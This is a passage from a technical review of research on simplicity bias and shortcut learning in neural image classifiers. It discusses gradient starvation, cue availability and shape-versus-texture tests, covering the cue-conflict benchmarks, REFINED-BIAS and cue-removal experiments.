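*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) uses a definition of simplicity that is easier to apply, based on the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes. If positive values of a measurement mean class A and negative values mean class B, the boundary needs one piece. If the classes alternate in five bands along the measurement, it needs four.

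Shah and colleagues gave networks one one-cut measurement and many five-band measurements, each of which predicted the label perfectly. To test whether the networks relied on a measurement, the researchers replaced its value in each example with one drawn at random from the data, which breaks its link to the label. Scrambling the one-cut measurement reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all the five-band measurements together did not change the networks' answers and barely changed their confidence. The researchers also proved that, in a network with one hidden layer, training puts far more weight on a one-cut measurement than on a three-band one.

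Their image test stacked a handwritten digit on top of a small photograph. One class always paired a zero with a car, and the other a one with a truck. Four modern CNNs all reached 100% accuracy by relying entirely on the digit, and swapping the photographs at random did not affect their accuracy. One of these networks, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% when it had only the photographs to learn from. Teney and colleagues' ordinary networks behaved in the same way on images made of four tiles.

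The bias can also reduce accuracy. Shah and colleagues made the simple measurement noisy, so that it gave the right answer at most 95% of the time, and left the complicated ones perfectly predictive. The networks still relied on the simple one and scored about 95% on new examples, while networks trained on the complicated measurements alone scored 100%. Combining several independently trained networks did not help, because each had learned the same cue.

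*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the task with stacked digits and photographs, and questions whether networks neglect the photograph completely. It treats the top-ranked components of a trained network as its most important features, and finds that networks generally do respond to the photograph. This may be compatible with Shah and colleagues' result, because their scrambling test measures only the effect on the network's output, and a network can process the photograph without the photograph affecting that output.

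Researchers also have no agreed definition of "simple". Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier studies used partly artificial images because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, lists several rival measures of simplicity, including the number of linear pieces, low frequency, the number of weights needed, and how well a linear classifier can read a cue before training. Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed problems. If so, finding that networks prefer simple cues is weak evidence for any one definition, because the others would usually predict the same choice.

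### What happens during training

Another explanation is the order in which a network learns cues. Once it has learned one cue, it makes few errors, so it has little left to correct by learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of it.

In a two-class task, the usual training loss for one image is log(1 + *e*<sup>−*m*</sup>), where *m* is the network's score in favour of the right label. The push that this image gives to the weights is proportional to

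1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*m*</sup>)

At the start, *m* is about zero and the push is 0.5. Suppose the museum's network learns colour quickly, until colour alone brings *m* to 5. The push is then about 0.007, some 75 times smaller. Stripes still predict the label perfectly, but training now does very little to make the network learn them. Pezeshki and colleagues give the example of a chess book in which red arrows mark the best moves. A network that has learned to read the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so further training on it does little to teach the network chess.

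Under certain conditions, making the stronger of two cues stronger provably reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The proof assumes a very wide network, two classes and two cues whose learning is linked. It also suggests a remedy, a penalty on large output scores. With this penalty, colour alone can't drive the scores as high, so training keeps pushing the network to learn other cues from the images.

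The researchers tried this on handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. Colour matched the label on 80 to 90% of training images but on 10% of test images. Ordinary training gave 23.7% test accuracy, and the penalty raised this to 68.4%. A network trained on grey digits reached 73.0%. When the test images contained colour without digits, the ordinary and penalised networks both scored 9.4%. So the penalised network had still learned colour, along with the digits' shapes.

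This is good evidence that the penalty helps a network learn a second cue. It is weaker evidence about why networks choose between equally good cues, because colour predicted the training labels better than shape did. The researchers had made a quarter of the labels wrong, so shape could match them at most 75% of the time. They also tuned the method using the test conditions.

In a test with photographs of celebrities, networks had to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, but average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%, so a developer choosing by average accuracy would have picked the network trained without the penalty.

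Starvation cannot be the whole explanation, however. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed how fast a network learns different parts of a task. In a very wide network, learning splits into independent parts, and the remaining error in each part shrinks as

*e*<sup>−*ηλt*</sup>

where *t* is training time, *η* is the step size and *λ* is a number that differs from part to part. If one part has a *λ* ten times larger than another, then by the time its error has fallen to 1% of the original, the slower part still has 63% of its error left.

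Lim and colleagues found that when most training images share a shortcut, the part of the task that carries the shortcut has a large *λ*. The network therefore learns that part early and still gives it more weight after training. In their analysis, this imbalance can persist even with a penalty like Pezeshki and colleagues'. They also derived the imbalance for squared-error loss, so it does not depend on the formula above.

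Their account starts from uneven numbers of images, for example when 95% of waterbirds appear in front of water. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for more research on how training unfolds, similarly suggests that networks may favour whatever patterns are most frequent in the data. The frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, may happen to be simple ones. The diagonal sets count against a plain version of this idea, because every value of every cue appears in equally many images and networks still favour colour. But frequency within an image could still matter, because a red triangle is red at every pixel, whereas its outline takes up only a few.

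### Availability and predictiveness

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictiveness, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract and use it. Calling a cue available merely because networks used it would be circular, so Hermann and colleagues changed availability directly, for instance by making the numbers that represent one cue larger.

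"On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning" compared each network with the best possible statistical classifier for the same data. Some reliance on a weaker cue can be correct when the cues carry partly independent evidence, so only reliance beyond that classifier's needs explaining. When two cues were each right 90% of the time, networks relied too heavily on the more available one, meaning the one easier to extract from the input. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the more available cue even if it was right less often. Deeper networks had a stronger bias, while networks built only from linear units had little.

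The theory behind this gives an explicit trade-off. Suppose cue 1 has availability *a*<sub>1</sub>, and *μ*<sub>1</sub> measures how far apart the two classes lie on it, with *a*<sub>2</sub> and *μ*<sub>2</sub> for cue 2. In a two-layer network whose hidden units turn negative sums into zero, as most modern networks' units do, the output is more sensitive to cue 1 when

*a*<sub>1</sub>*μ*<sub>1</sub> > *a*<sub>2</sub>*μ*<sub>2</sub>

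A cue that is right 90% of the time has a *μ* of about 1.28, and one that is right 80% of the time has a *μ* of about 0.84. By this formula, the classifier relies more on the less reliable cue once that cue is a little over 1.5 times as available as the other. The proof uses several approximations, and the difference between the cues appears only in a very small, ninth-order term, so the proof gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size.

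Hermann and colleagues used images of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, and varied the sizes of the two shapes. An 18-layer CNN favoured the larger shape when both colours were equally predictive. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the CNN favoured the circle even when its colour was less predictive. Size alone can therefore determine which of two cues of the same type a network favours, which fits the idea that colour has an advantage because it covers the whole object.

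### More training data

If easy cues win because they are easy, more data might change the outcome. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, *N* is the number of training images, and *D* is the number of bits wasted per image because the rule predicts imperfectly. Suppose a simple rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.5 bits per image, while a complicated one takes 1,100 bits and wastes 0.1. The complicated rule costs 1,000 bits more but saves 0.4 bits on each image, so it becomes the cheaper choice after 2,500 images.

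On coloured digits, Marty and colleagues found that networks switched cues in the order this calculation predicts. More data could help by shifting networks from colour to the digit's shape, but it could also do harm. The researchers added many small watermarks that revealed where an image came from. These were highly predictive, but there were so many that they were hard to learn. With enough images, the theory favours a rule that uses the watermarks, and that rule may fail on images from a new source.

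When two cues are equally good, the rules based on them waste the same number of bits per image, so under the formula the simpler rule has the lower total however many images there are. More photographs of the same two kinds of fish would therefore never make the museum's network switch from colour to stripes. Only photographs in which colour and stripes indicate different kinds of fish would do that.

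Real networks don't always follow the calculation. Shah and colleagues' networks relied on a 95% cue although they had enough examples to learn the perfect ones. In Paren's experiments, networks had to tell whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of binary digits was odd or even, which was harder with longer strings. With a fixed amount of training, transformers were sometimes less accurate when they had more distinct examples, because they learned more slowly. Simpler fully connected networks improved steadily with more data and coped better with complicated cues, while transformers were less easily misled by noise. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings, so the contrast may not be due to architecture alone. The task didn't involve images, but the results are a reason for caution about any ranking of cues meant to apply to all networks.

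### From toy images to photographs

In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) planted a cue in real photographs by laying a faint texture over each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Each class had its own texture, and the researchers varied how often the texture matched the object's class in training. They then trained simple linear classifiers on the activity of seven frozen image representations. The table gives the average results in percent.

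| Training images with matching texture | Accuracy when texture matches | Follows object when they conflict | Follows texture when they conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 57.9 | 56.9 | 4.9 |
| 50% | 84.0 | 50.8 | 18.3 |
| 75% | 91.3 | 44.9 | 29.3 |
| 100% | 100.0 | 11.4 | 85.5 |

The classifiers that did best on matching images did worst when texture and object conflicted. The classifiers in the top rows might simply be less well trained, so Park and colleagues also compared pairs with nearly equal accuracy. In one pair, both classifiers used the activity of the same frozen vision transformer. The first was trained on pictures in which the texture matched the object half the time, and the second on degraded pictures in which it always matched. On matching images, the first scored 89.4% and the second 89.1%. When texture and object conflicted, the first identified the object 72.5%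 of the time and the second 3.7%. Two classifiers can therefore rely on different cues even when they share all their internal activity and have almost the same accuracy.

The strength of the texture also mattered, as Hermann and colleagues' work on availability would suggest. When the texture had always matched the object in training, classifiers identified the object in 28.2% of conflicts with the faintest overlay and 7.8% with the strongest. The result was less stable when whole networks were trained from the start. Networks that had first seen unreliable textures identified the object in 30.5% of conflicts, but this fell to 4.7% after a single pass through images with a strong texture shortcut.

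Park and colleagues limit their conclusions to artificial overlays, and the same caution applies to all these experiments. A planted cue is separate from the object, and researchers know what it is and how reliably it predicts the label. In ordinary photographs, colour, texture and shape depend on one another, nobody knows exactly how well each predicts the label, and there may be other cues that no one has identified. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of simplicity bias depended on carefully controlled datasets, and proposes a measure based on frequency to avoid this. It also distinguishes between image tasks, since a bias towards simple rules may play a different role in each.

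Hermann and colleagues also tested more ordinary conditions, using the same bird images as Lee and colleagues. They kept the bird's appearance 99% predictive of the label and varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on mismatched images fell much further than it would have for a statistically optimal classifier. Accuracy recovered somewhat when they made the bird larger, removed patches of the background or took away its colour. So availability also affects which cue a classifier uses in photographs, at least between two cues that the researchers picked in advance.

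However, the ranking of cues may not carry over from toy images to photographs. Hermann and Lampinen's networks favoured shape over texture, whereas CNNs trained on ImageNet tend to favour texture. Researchers who build toy images choose the size of the shapes and how distinct the textures look, and those choices can change which cue is easier to learn.

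## Tests that set shape against texture

The evidence that ImageNet-trained CNNs favour texture comes mostly from pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Psychologists call this a cue conflict. A classifier that labels the picture "cat" has used shape, and one that labels it "elephant" has used texture. Most later studies use the pictures created for *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018).

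The researchers had first tested CNNs on pictures without texture, using black silhouettes and line drawings. The CNNs did much worse than people, which suggested that they needed texture. But they had trained only on photographs, and CNNs often fail on unfamiliar kinds of pictures. Conflict pictures reduce this problem because they look more like photographs.

### Building and scoring the pictures

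The researchers collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories such as bear, bottle, clock and truck. They also collected 48 pictures of textures, three per category. For an animal, the texture picture shows a patch of skin or fur. For a manufactured object such as a bottle, it usually shows many bottles side by side. The researchers used only source pictures that four CNNs all classified correctly.

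A technique called style transfer then merged an object with a texture. It adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the picture produces a chosen pattern of activity in a CNN. In the deeper layers, that activity should match what the object photograph produces, which keeps the object's parts and edges in place. The new picture should also match the texture picture on this quantity, for every pair of filters *i* and *j* in a layer:

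*G*<sub>*ij*</sub> = Σ<sub>*p*</sub> *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*) *F*<sub>*j*</sub>(*p*)

Here *F*<sub>*i*</sub>(*p*) is how strongly filter *i* responds at position *p*. The sum covers every position, so it records which filters respond together but not where. The new picture therefore takes on the surface patterns of the texture picture but not its layout.

There are 16 × 16 = 256 ways to pair a shape category with a texture category. Five pictures for each pair make 1,280. In 80 of them the shape and the texture come from the same category, so there is no conflict, and the scoring leaves them out. On the other 1,200,

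shape score = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Answers that match neither cue don't count. The researchers translated ImageNet's 1,000 labels into the 16 categories, with "tabby cat" counting as "cat".

Ten people took the same test. They saw each picture for a fraction of a second and then had 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons, without being told to attend to shape or texture. Their shape score was 95.9%. AlexNet scored 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16, another CNN, 17.2%.

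### Changing the preference by changing the training images

To test whether the architecture was responsible, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Texture then no longer helped predict the label, but the outlines mostly survived. They used a different style-transfer method from the one used to make the test pictures, so that a network could not do well just by learning one method's quirks. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape score of 81%, compared with 22% after ordinary training.

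So the same architecture can acquire either preference. But the network trained on stylised images was much less accurate on ordinary photographs, at 60.2% compared with 76.1%. The researchers therefore trained one version on both kinds of image, and made another by training that version further on ordinary images alone. Kim, Lee and colleagues later gave both versions the conflict test in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026).

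| Training images for ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary images | Shape score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 22% |
| Stylised | 60.2% | 81% |
| Both | 74.6% | 37% |
| Both, then ordinary | 76.7% | 23% |

The version that overtook the ordinary network in accuracy had lost nearly all of its extra preference for shape. It was also better at locating objects in photographs, scoring 75.1 on a standard measure, compared with 70.7 for the ordinary network. Geirhos and colleagues attributed this gain to a shape-based representation. If so, the conflict test doesn't detect this benefit, because the two networks have almost the same shape score.

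### High accuracy from small patches

A network can do well on ImageNet without access to an object's overall shape. Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge showed this with BagNets, modified versions of ResNet-50 in which no unit before the final pooling step responds to more than a small square patch of the image. A BagNet scores each patch for every label and adds up the scores, regardless of how the patches are arranged. The smallest patches are 9 by 9 pixels, less than 0.2% of the area of a standard 224-by-224-pixel image.

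With these patches, the true label was among the network's top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet test images. This rose to 80.3% with 17-pixel patches and 86.4% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. When Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested the same designs on stylised images, the 9-pixel network reached 10.0% and ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. This fits the idea that stylisation removes most of the useful local information.

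BagNets also provide a comparison at nearly equal accuracy. Kim and colleagues report that the 17-pixel BagNet's first guess is right for 58.7% of ordinary test images, and AlexNet's for 56.5%. AlexNet, whose later units respond to areas up to 167 pixels wide, had a shape score of 26% in their tests, compared with 5% for the BagNet.

The BagNet results show that local detail is enough for a fairly accurate ImageNet classifier, but not that ordinary CNNs work the same way. ResNet-50 is considerably more accurate than any of the BagNets, so it must also use information from larger areas of the image.

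### Augmentation, training objective and architecture

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied how a network's preference is affected by more ordinary choices than training on paintings, beginning with how developers vary their training images. ImageNet networks usually train on random crops, which may contain as little as 8% of the photograph. A small crop often cuts off an object's outline but leaves plenty of its texture. When the researchers used crops from the centre instead, ResNet-50's shape score rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

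They then went back to random crops and altered the colour and sharpness of some of the training images. Each row of the table adds one change to those above it.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ordinary images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crops only | 76.6% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% |
| + distorted colours | 76.9% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% |
| + blur | 76.8% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% |
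| + random noise | 75.9% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| + crops of at least 64% | 73.5% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% |
| + more frequent alterations | 72.0% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% |
| + longer training | 71.1% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% |

The top three networks differ by only 0.3 points in accuracy, yet their shape scores range from 19.5% to 30.7%. Networks further down have a stronger preference for shape but lower accuracy.

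The training objective affected these networks' preference for shape less than the image alterations and training schedule did. SimCLR trains a network without labels, by teaching it to produce similar internal activity for differently altered copies of the same image. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a shape score of 37.0%, compared with 21.9% for an ordinarily trained one. But when Hermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with labels, using the same image alterations and schedule as SimCLR, it scored 40.4%. Its accuracy was 76.3%, against 75.8% for the ordinary network. Two networks with the same architecture, the same labelled photographs and nearly the same accuracy therefore differed by 18.5 points in their preference for shape.

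A CNN can learn shape as easily as texture. Hermann and colleagues trained networks on images of large letters made up of many small copies of another letter. Some networks had to name the large letter, which is the shape, and others the small one, which is the texture. The networks trained to name the large letter were at least as accurate as those trained to name the small one. The researchers conclude that the preference for texture comes mainly from ImageNet and the way developers train on it.

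Accuracy is a poor guide to the shape score. Among 16 architectures trained with the same settings, the more accurate networks tended to have higher shape scores. But when the images for one architecture were altered in different ways, higher shape scores often came with lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same change in direction on the original pictures.

The transformer architecture alone doesn't seem to make image classifiers prefer shape. When Hermann and colleagues replaced every convolution in a ResNet-50 with a local form of self-attention, the operation transformers use to compare parts of an image, the shape score was 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the original design. Kim and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained transformers, some of them hybrids with convolutions, and counted answers over all 1,000 labels. The transformers' answers matched the texture rather than the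 shape in 66% to 79% of the conflicts, compared with 81% for ResNet-50 and 73% for the deeper ResNet-101. The transformers were also trained on more heavily altered images, so even these small differences may not come from architecture.

### Models that connect images with language

Shape scores are much higher for models that learn from images and text together. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested vision-language models on the original pictures. These models connect an image network to a language model and can answer questions about a picture. When asked to pick the best description from the 16 categories, the models from 2023 and 2024 had shape scores between 52.9% and 73.8%. CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, scored about 60%. Many of the tested models used CLIP as their image network, and some scored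 higher than CLIP while others scored lower.

The wording of the question also affected the shape score. Different prompts moved InternVL-Chat 1.1's score between 49% and 72%, with little change in how often it named one of the two cues. A vision-language model therefore has no single shape score that holds for every prompt. Instructions also affect people's scores to some extent. When Geirhos and colleagues told participants to ignore shape and click on the texture, the participants' shape score fell from 96% to about 70%.

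More recent work has found that models trained in other ways lean towards shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports, on its own small conflict set, a clear shift from texture to shape in image networks trained with guidance from language. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tested models that learn both to classify images and to generate them. The models with more emphasis on generation leaned further towards shape, though the result varied a lot between kinds of object.

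By late 2026 researchers were applying the method to other cues. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested families of vision-language models, including Qwen3.5, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, on seven conflicts, none of which directly opposed shape and texture. In one, a photograph of an object carried the written name of a different object. People chose the depicted object 67.5% of the time, InternVL3.5-8B 56.7% and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%. Across Qwen3.5 models of different sizes, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%.

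Another of these conflicts, closer to the original question, joins the coarse, blurry content of one picture to the fine detail of another. People followed the coarse content 79.5% of the time, compared with 44.1% for Gemma-4-12B and 60.4% for InternVL3.5-8B. How much a prompt can change a model's preference may depend on which cues conflict. Telling Gemma-4-12B to use the coarse content raised its figure only to 56.5%, whereas a prompt could raise its choice of written words from 6.6% to 98.7%.

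### Whether the pictures favour texture

In the original conflict pictures, style transfer spreads the texture across the whole image. The shape occupies only part of the image, and the textured background can hide its edges. In the psychology experiments that inspired this research, children usually see textured objects against a plain background.

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, gradually faded the background of the original pictures to white. They also changed the task to resemble the one used with children. Each trial had a reference picture, a second picture with the same shape and a third with the same texture. The network's choice was whichever of the second and third pictures produced internal activity more like the reference's. This method gives a result for every trial, including those the original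 scoring would discard.

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 matched by shape in only 2% of trials with the full background, but in slightly more than half with a white background. The vision transformer and CLIP rose to between 70% and 80%. Every model the researchers tested matched by shape more often as the background faded, and they saw a very similar pattern when they applied the original scoring to the models trained with labels.

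An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights also showed a strong shape preference. The matching shapes were in exactly the same position, so overlapping pixels may have been enough to make the activity similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the objects in random places. The results varied more, but all the models still matched by shape more often than expected by chance.

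Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, offer a more general explanation, that a CNN prefers whichever cue covers more pixels. They trained an 18-layer CNN on simple drawings that each combined two cues, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, and tested it on new combinations. The more pixels a cue covered, the more the CNN preferred it, whether it was a colour, a shape or a texture. Swapping the sizes of the large and small cues reversed the preferences. This agrees with the planted-cue experiments' findings about size.

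Wolff and Wolff also tested an ordinary ResNet-50, without changing the network, on altered versions of the original conflict pictures. Its shape score was 21.4% before the alterations. Replacing the textured background with white raised it to 66.3%. Halving the object's width and height as well raised it to 87.7%. Shrinking an object this way removes more texture than shape, because it leaves a quarter of the surface but half the length of the outline.

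A white background also makes the outline stand out more, so some of the increase may come from a stronger shape cue. But the score was still 55.2% when they put a landscape photograph behind the object. Geirhos and colleagues had earlier filled plain silhouettes with texture and found that the CNNs' preference for texture weakened but did not disappear. Wolff and Wolff suggest that silhouettes lose too much shape information because they have no internal edges.

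These results undermine the idea that 22% is a fixed property of ResNet-50, but they cast less doubt on comparisons between models. With a white background, the ordinary ResNet-50 still favoured shape less than any other trained model that Tartaglini and colleagues tested. However, there is no agreed way to tell when a picture contains equal amounts of shape and texture, so a score of 50% does not necessarily mean that a network has no preference.

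### Recognisable cues and a replacement test

A conflict test also assumes that both cues are recognisable. Geirhos and colleagues had noted that many of their pictures seemed hard for both people and networks. Kim and colleagues measured this by asking 22 people to name the shape and the texture in the original images. People recognised the shape in 78% of cases and the texture in 42%, and they agreed with one another much less about texture. In some pictures, though, the texture makes the shape unrecognisable, as with a keyboard heavily covered in elephant skin.

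This changes what the human score of 96% means. People may well prefer shape, but they also can't choose a texture they don't recognise, so the gap between people and CNNs must partly reflect which cues each can make out in these pictures.

The formula also hides how often a model recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2%. Its score is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A model that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% gets the same score, although it recognises ten times as many cues. A model's shape score can also rise just because it gets worse at recognising texture, without getting any better at recognising shape.

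They also object to the 16 categories. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second among 1,000 labels, leaving out "rabbit" changes its answer to "cat". The test may then credit it with following a cue even though its first choice was wrong. With the full list of labels, ImageNet-trained CNNs on average named the shape in only 4% of the original pictures and the texture in 21%.

Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, tests each cue with separate pictures. Ten of its 20 categories have a distinctive shape, such as hourglass, and the other ten have a distinctive texture, such as strawberry. Each category has 300 pictures. For shape, a program isolates the object, blurs its surface and draws its remaining contours in white on black. For texture, it cuts patches from inside the object and rearranges them, so the outline is lost. People recognised 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures.

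The scoring uses all 1,000 labels and gives partial credit when the right one is near the top of the network's ranking:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> 1/*r*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *N* is the number of pictures and *r*<sub>*i*</sub> is the position of the right label for picture *i*. A right label in first place scores 1, in second place 0.5 and in hundredth place 0.01. Shape and texture sensitivity are scored separately, so a network can do well or badly on both. Kim and colleagues also calculate a preference by dividing the shape sensitivity by the sum of the shape and texture sensitivities.

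The new benchmark changes some comparisons and leaves others standing:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Original shape score | New shape sensitivity | New texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 58.7% | 5% | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 26% | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 22% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 29% | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| InceptionV3 | 77.3% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.52 |

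ResNet-101 and InceptionV3 are equally accurate and get very different results on the original test, but they are about as good as each other at recognising isolated shapes and isolated textures. The BagNet and AlexNet differ on both tests, so they are a more convincing example of two networks with similar accuracy that use different cues. ResNet-50, the standard example of a network that favours texture, is almost evenly balanced between texture and shape.

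The separate scores also help compare training methods. Adversarial training exposes a network to images with small changes designed to cause mistakes. One ResNet-50 trained this way had an original shape score of 74%, against 22% for the ordinary version. But on the new measures it was less sensitive than the ordinary version to both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture (0.50 against 0.57). The network that trained on stylised and ordinary images and then on ordinary images alone had a shape sensitivity of 0.68, although its original shape score had barely changed.

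REFINED-BIAS also has weaknesses. It compares the shapes of some categories with the textures of others, so the measured balance between shape and texture depends on which categories the researchers chose. When they tried less distinctive categories, the benchmark no longer showed the expected effect of training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape. They had also judged the benchmark partly by whether it showed those effects, which assumes that the methods work as intended. Its pictures also no longer set shape against texture. The benchmark measures how well a network recognises each cue alone, but a network could recognise shapes well and still follow texture whenever the two disagree.

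### What winning a conflict shows

The original test measures which cue a network prefers when shape and texture conflict, not whether it relies on that cue. In most ordinary photographs shape and texture indicate the same label, so a network can prefer texture without depending on it. The museum's double-weight classifier likewise preferred colour but could classify without it.

The shape score also records only which cue a model favoured, not how strongly, so a model that was almost undecided each time could get the same score as one that was nearly certain. In a 2024 study of three vision-language models, Gavrikov and colleagues found that the models placed nearly all their confidence in one cue. In one model, the two most likely answers included both the shape and the texture for only 17.7% of the pictures.

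A network may still encode a cue that its answers don't follow. Hermann and colleagues trained simple classifiers to identify the shape or texture category from AlexNet's last convolutional layer while it processed the conflict pictures. These classifiers identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%, even though AlexNet's own answers mostly followed texture. The conflict test can't show whether AlexNet relies on that shape information in ordinary photographs. Researchers who measure reliance by removing cues have disputed the claim that ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture.

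## Tests that remove shape, texture or colour

A removal test measures how much a classifier relies on a cue by weakening that cue and recording retained accuracy, the share of its original accuracy that the classifier keeps. The remaining cues still indicate the right label, whereas in a conflict test shape and texture indicate different labels.

Retained accuracy has a floor that depends on the number of classes. A two-class network that falls from 95% to pure guessing still retains 53%, while a network with 1,000 classes would retain almost nothing. To compare tasks of different sizes, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, by Tom Burgert and three colleagues, subtracts the chance level first:

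(*A*<sub>altered</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>) / (*A*<sub>original</sub> − *A*<sub>chance</sub>)

Guessing then counts as 0 whatever the number of classes.

### What each operation damages

No known operation removes only the texture from a photograph. Patch shuffling, the usual way to disrupt shape, also changes more than its target. It cuts the image into a grid of squares and rearranges them at random. On a standard 224-pixel image, a 3-by-3 grid gives squares about 75 pixels wide. A square that size can hold a dog's whole head, so the shuffle mostly disturbs the arrangement of parts, which Burgert's team calls global shape. A 6-by-6 grid gives squares about 37 pixels wide and also breaks up the parts, or local shape. The squares keep their surface patterns, but shuffling them adds straight edges that weren't in the photograph and mixes pieces of the background with pieces of the object.

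Grid distortion is a milder way to disrupt shape. It stretches and squeezes the image like a rubber sheet, which bends outlines without cutting them.

Researchers weaken texture by smoothing the image. Gaussian blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, which removes fine textures such as fur and grass but also softens outlines. A bilateral filter gives most weight to neighbours of similar colour, so it smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges fairly sharp. The simplest way to remove colour is to convert the image to greyscale. This can erase an edge between two colours of equal brightness, but most edges and patterns survive.

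Burgert et al. and Jiang et al. both measured these side effects on 800 ImageNet photographs. To measure fine detail, they recorded how much brightness varies within small windows and how much of the image's energy lies in its finest patterns. To measure outlines, they compared the edges in the altered image with those at the same positions in the original. The table shows the average of the two measures for fine detail and of the two for outlines, with the original image at 100%.

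| Operation | Fine detail left | Match with original outlines |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Patch shuffling, 6 by 6 | 100% | 18% |
| Grid distortion | 81% | 12% |
| Greyscale | 99% | 100% |

The bilateral filter leaves about half the fine detail in place, whereas shuffling destroys more than four-fifths of the match between outlines. A network that loses more accuracy to shuffling may therefore rely on shape, or shuffling may just be the harsher operation. Both measures also have limits. The figure for fine detail can't exceed 100%, so it doesn't reflect the extra edges that shuffling creates. The figure for outlines depends on exact position, and it fell sharply when Jiang and colleagues moved an image sideways by five pixels, a shift nobody would notice.

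### A ResNet-50 without texture and without local shape

Burgert and colleagues tested 20 people and 12 networks on 50 photographs from each of 16 categories. Each person saw an image for a fifth of a second, followed by a flash of visual noise, and then picked a category or pressed "not clear". The categories appeared as written names because the team suspected that the outlines on the icons used in the cue-conflict experiment had nudged people towards shape. Nobody saw more than one version of the same photograph. For the networks, the team added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet labels in each category, and counted an answer as right only if the correct category's total was above 0.5.

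The table gives accuracy on the original photographs, then the accuracy retained after each cue was removed. Shuffling removed shape, the bilateral filter removed texture, and greyscale removed colour.

| | Original accuracy | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
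| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNetV2 (CNN) | 93.2% | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
| DeiT (vision transformer) | 93.2% | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 93.6% | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

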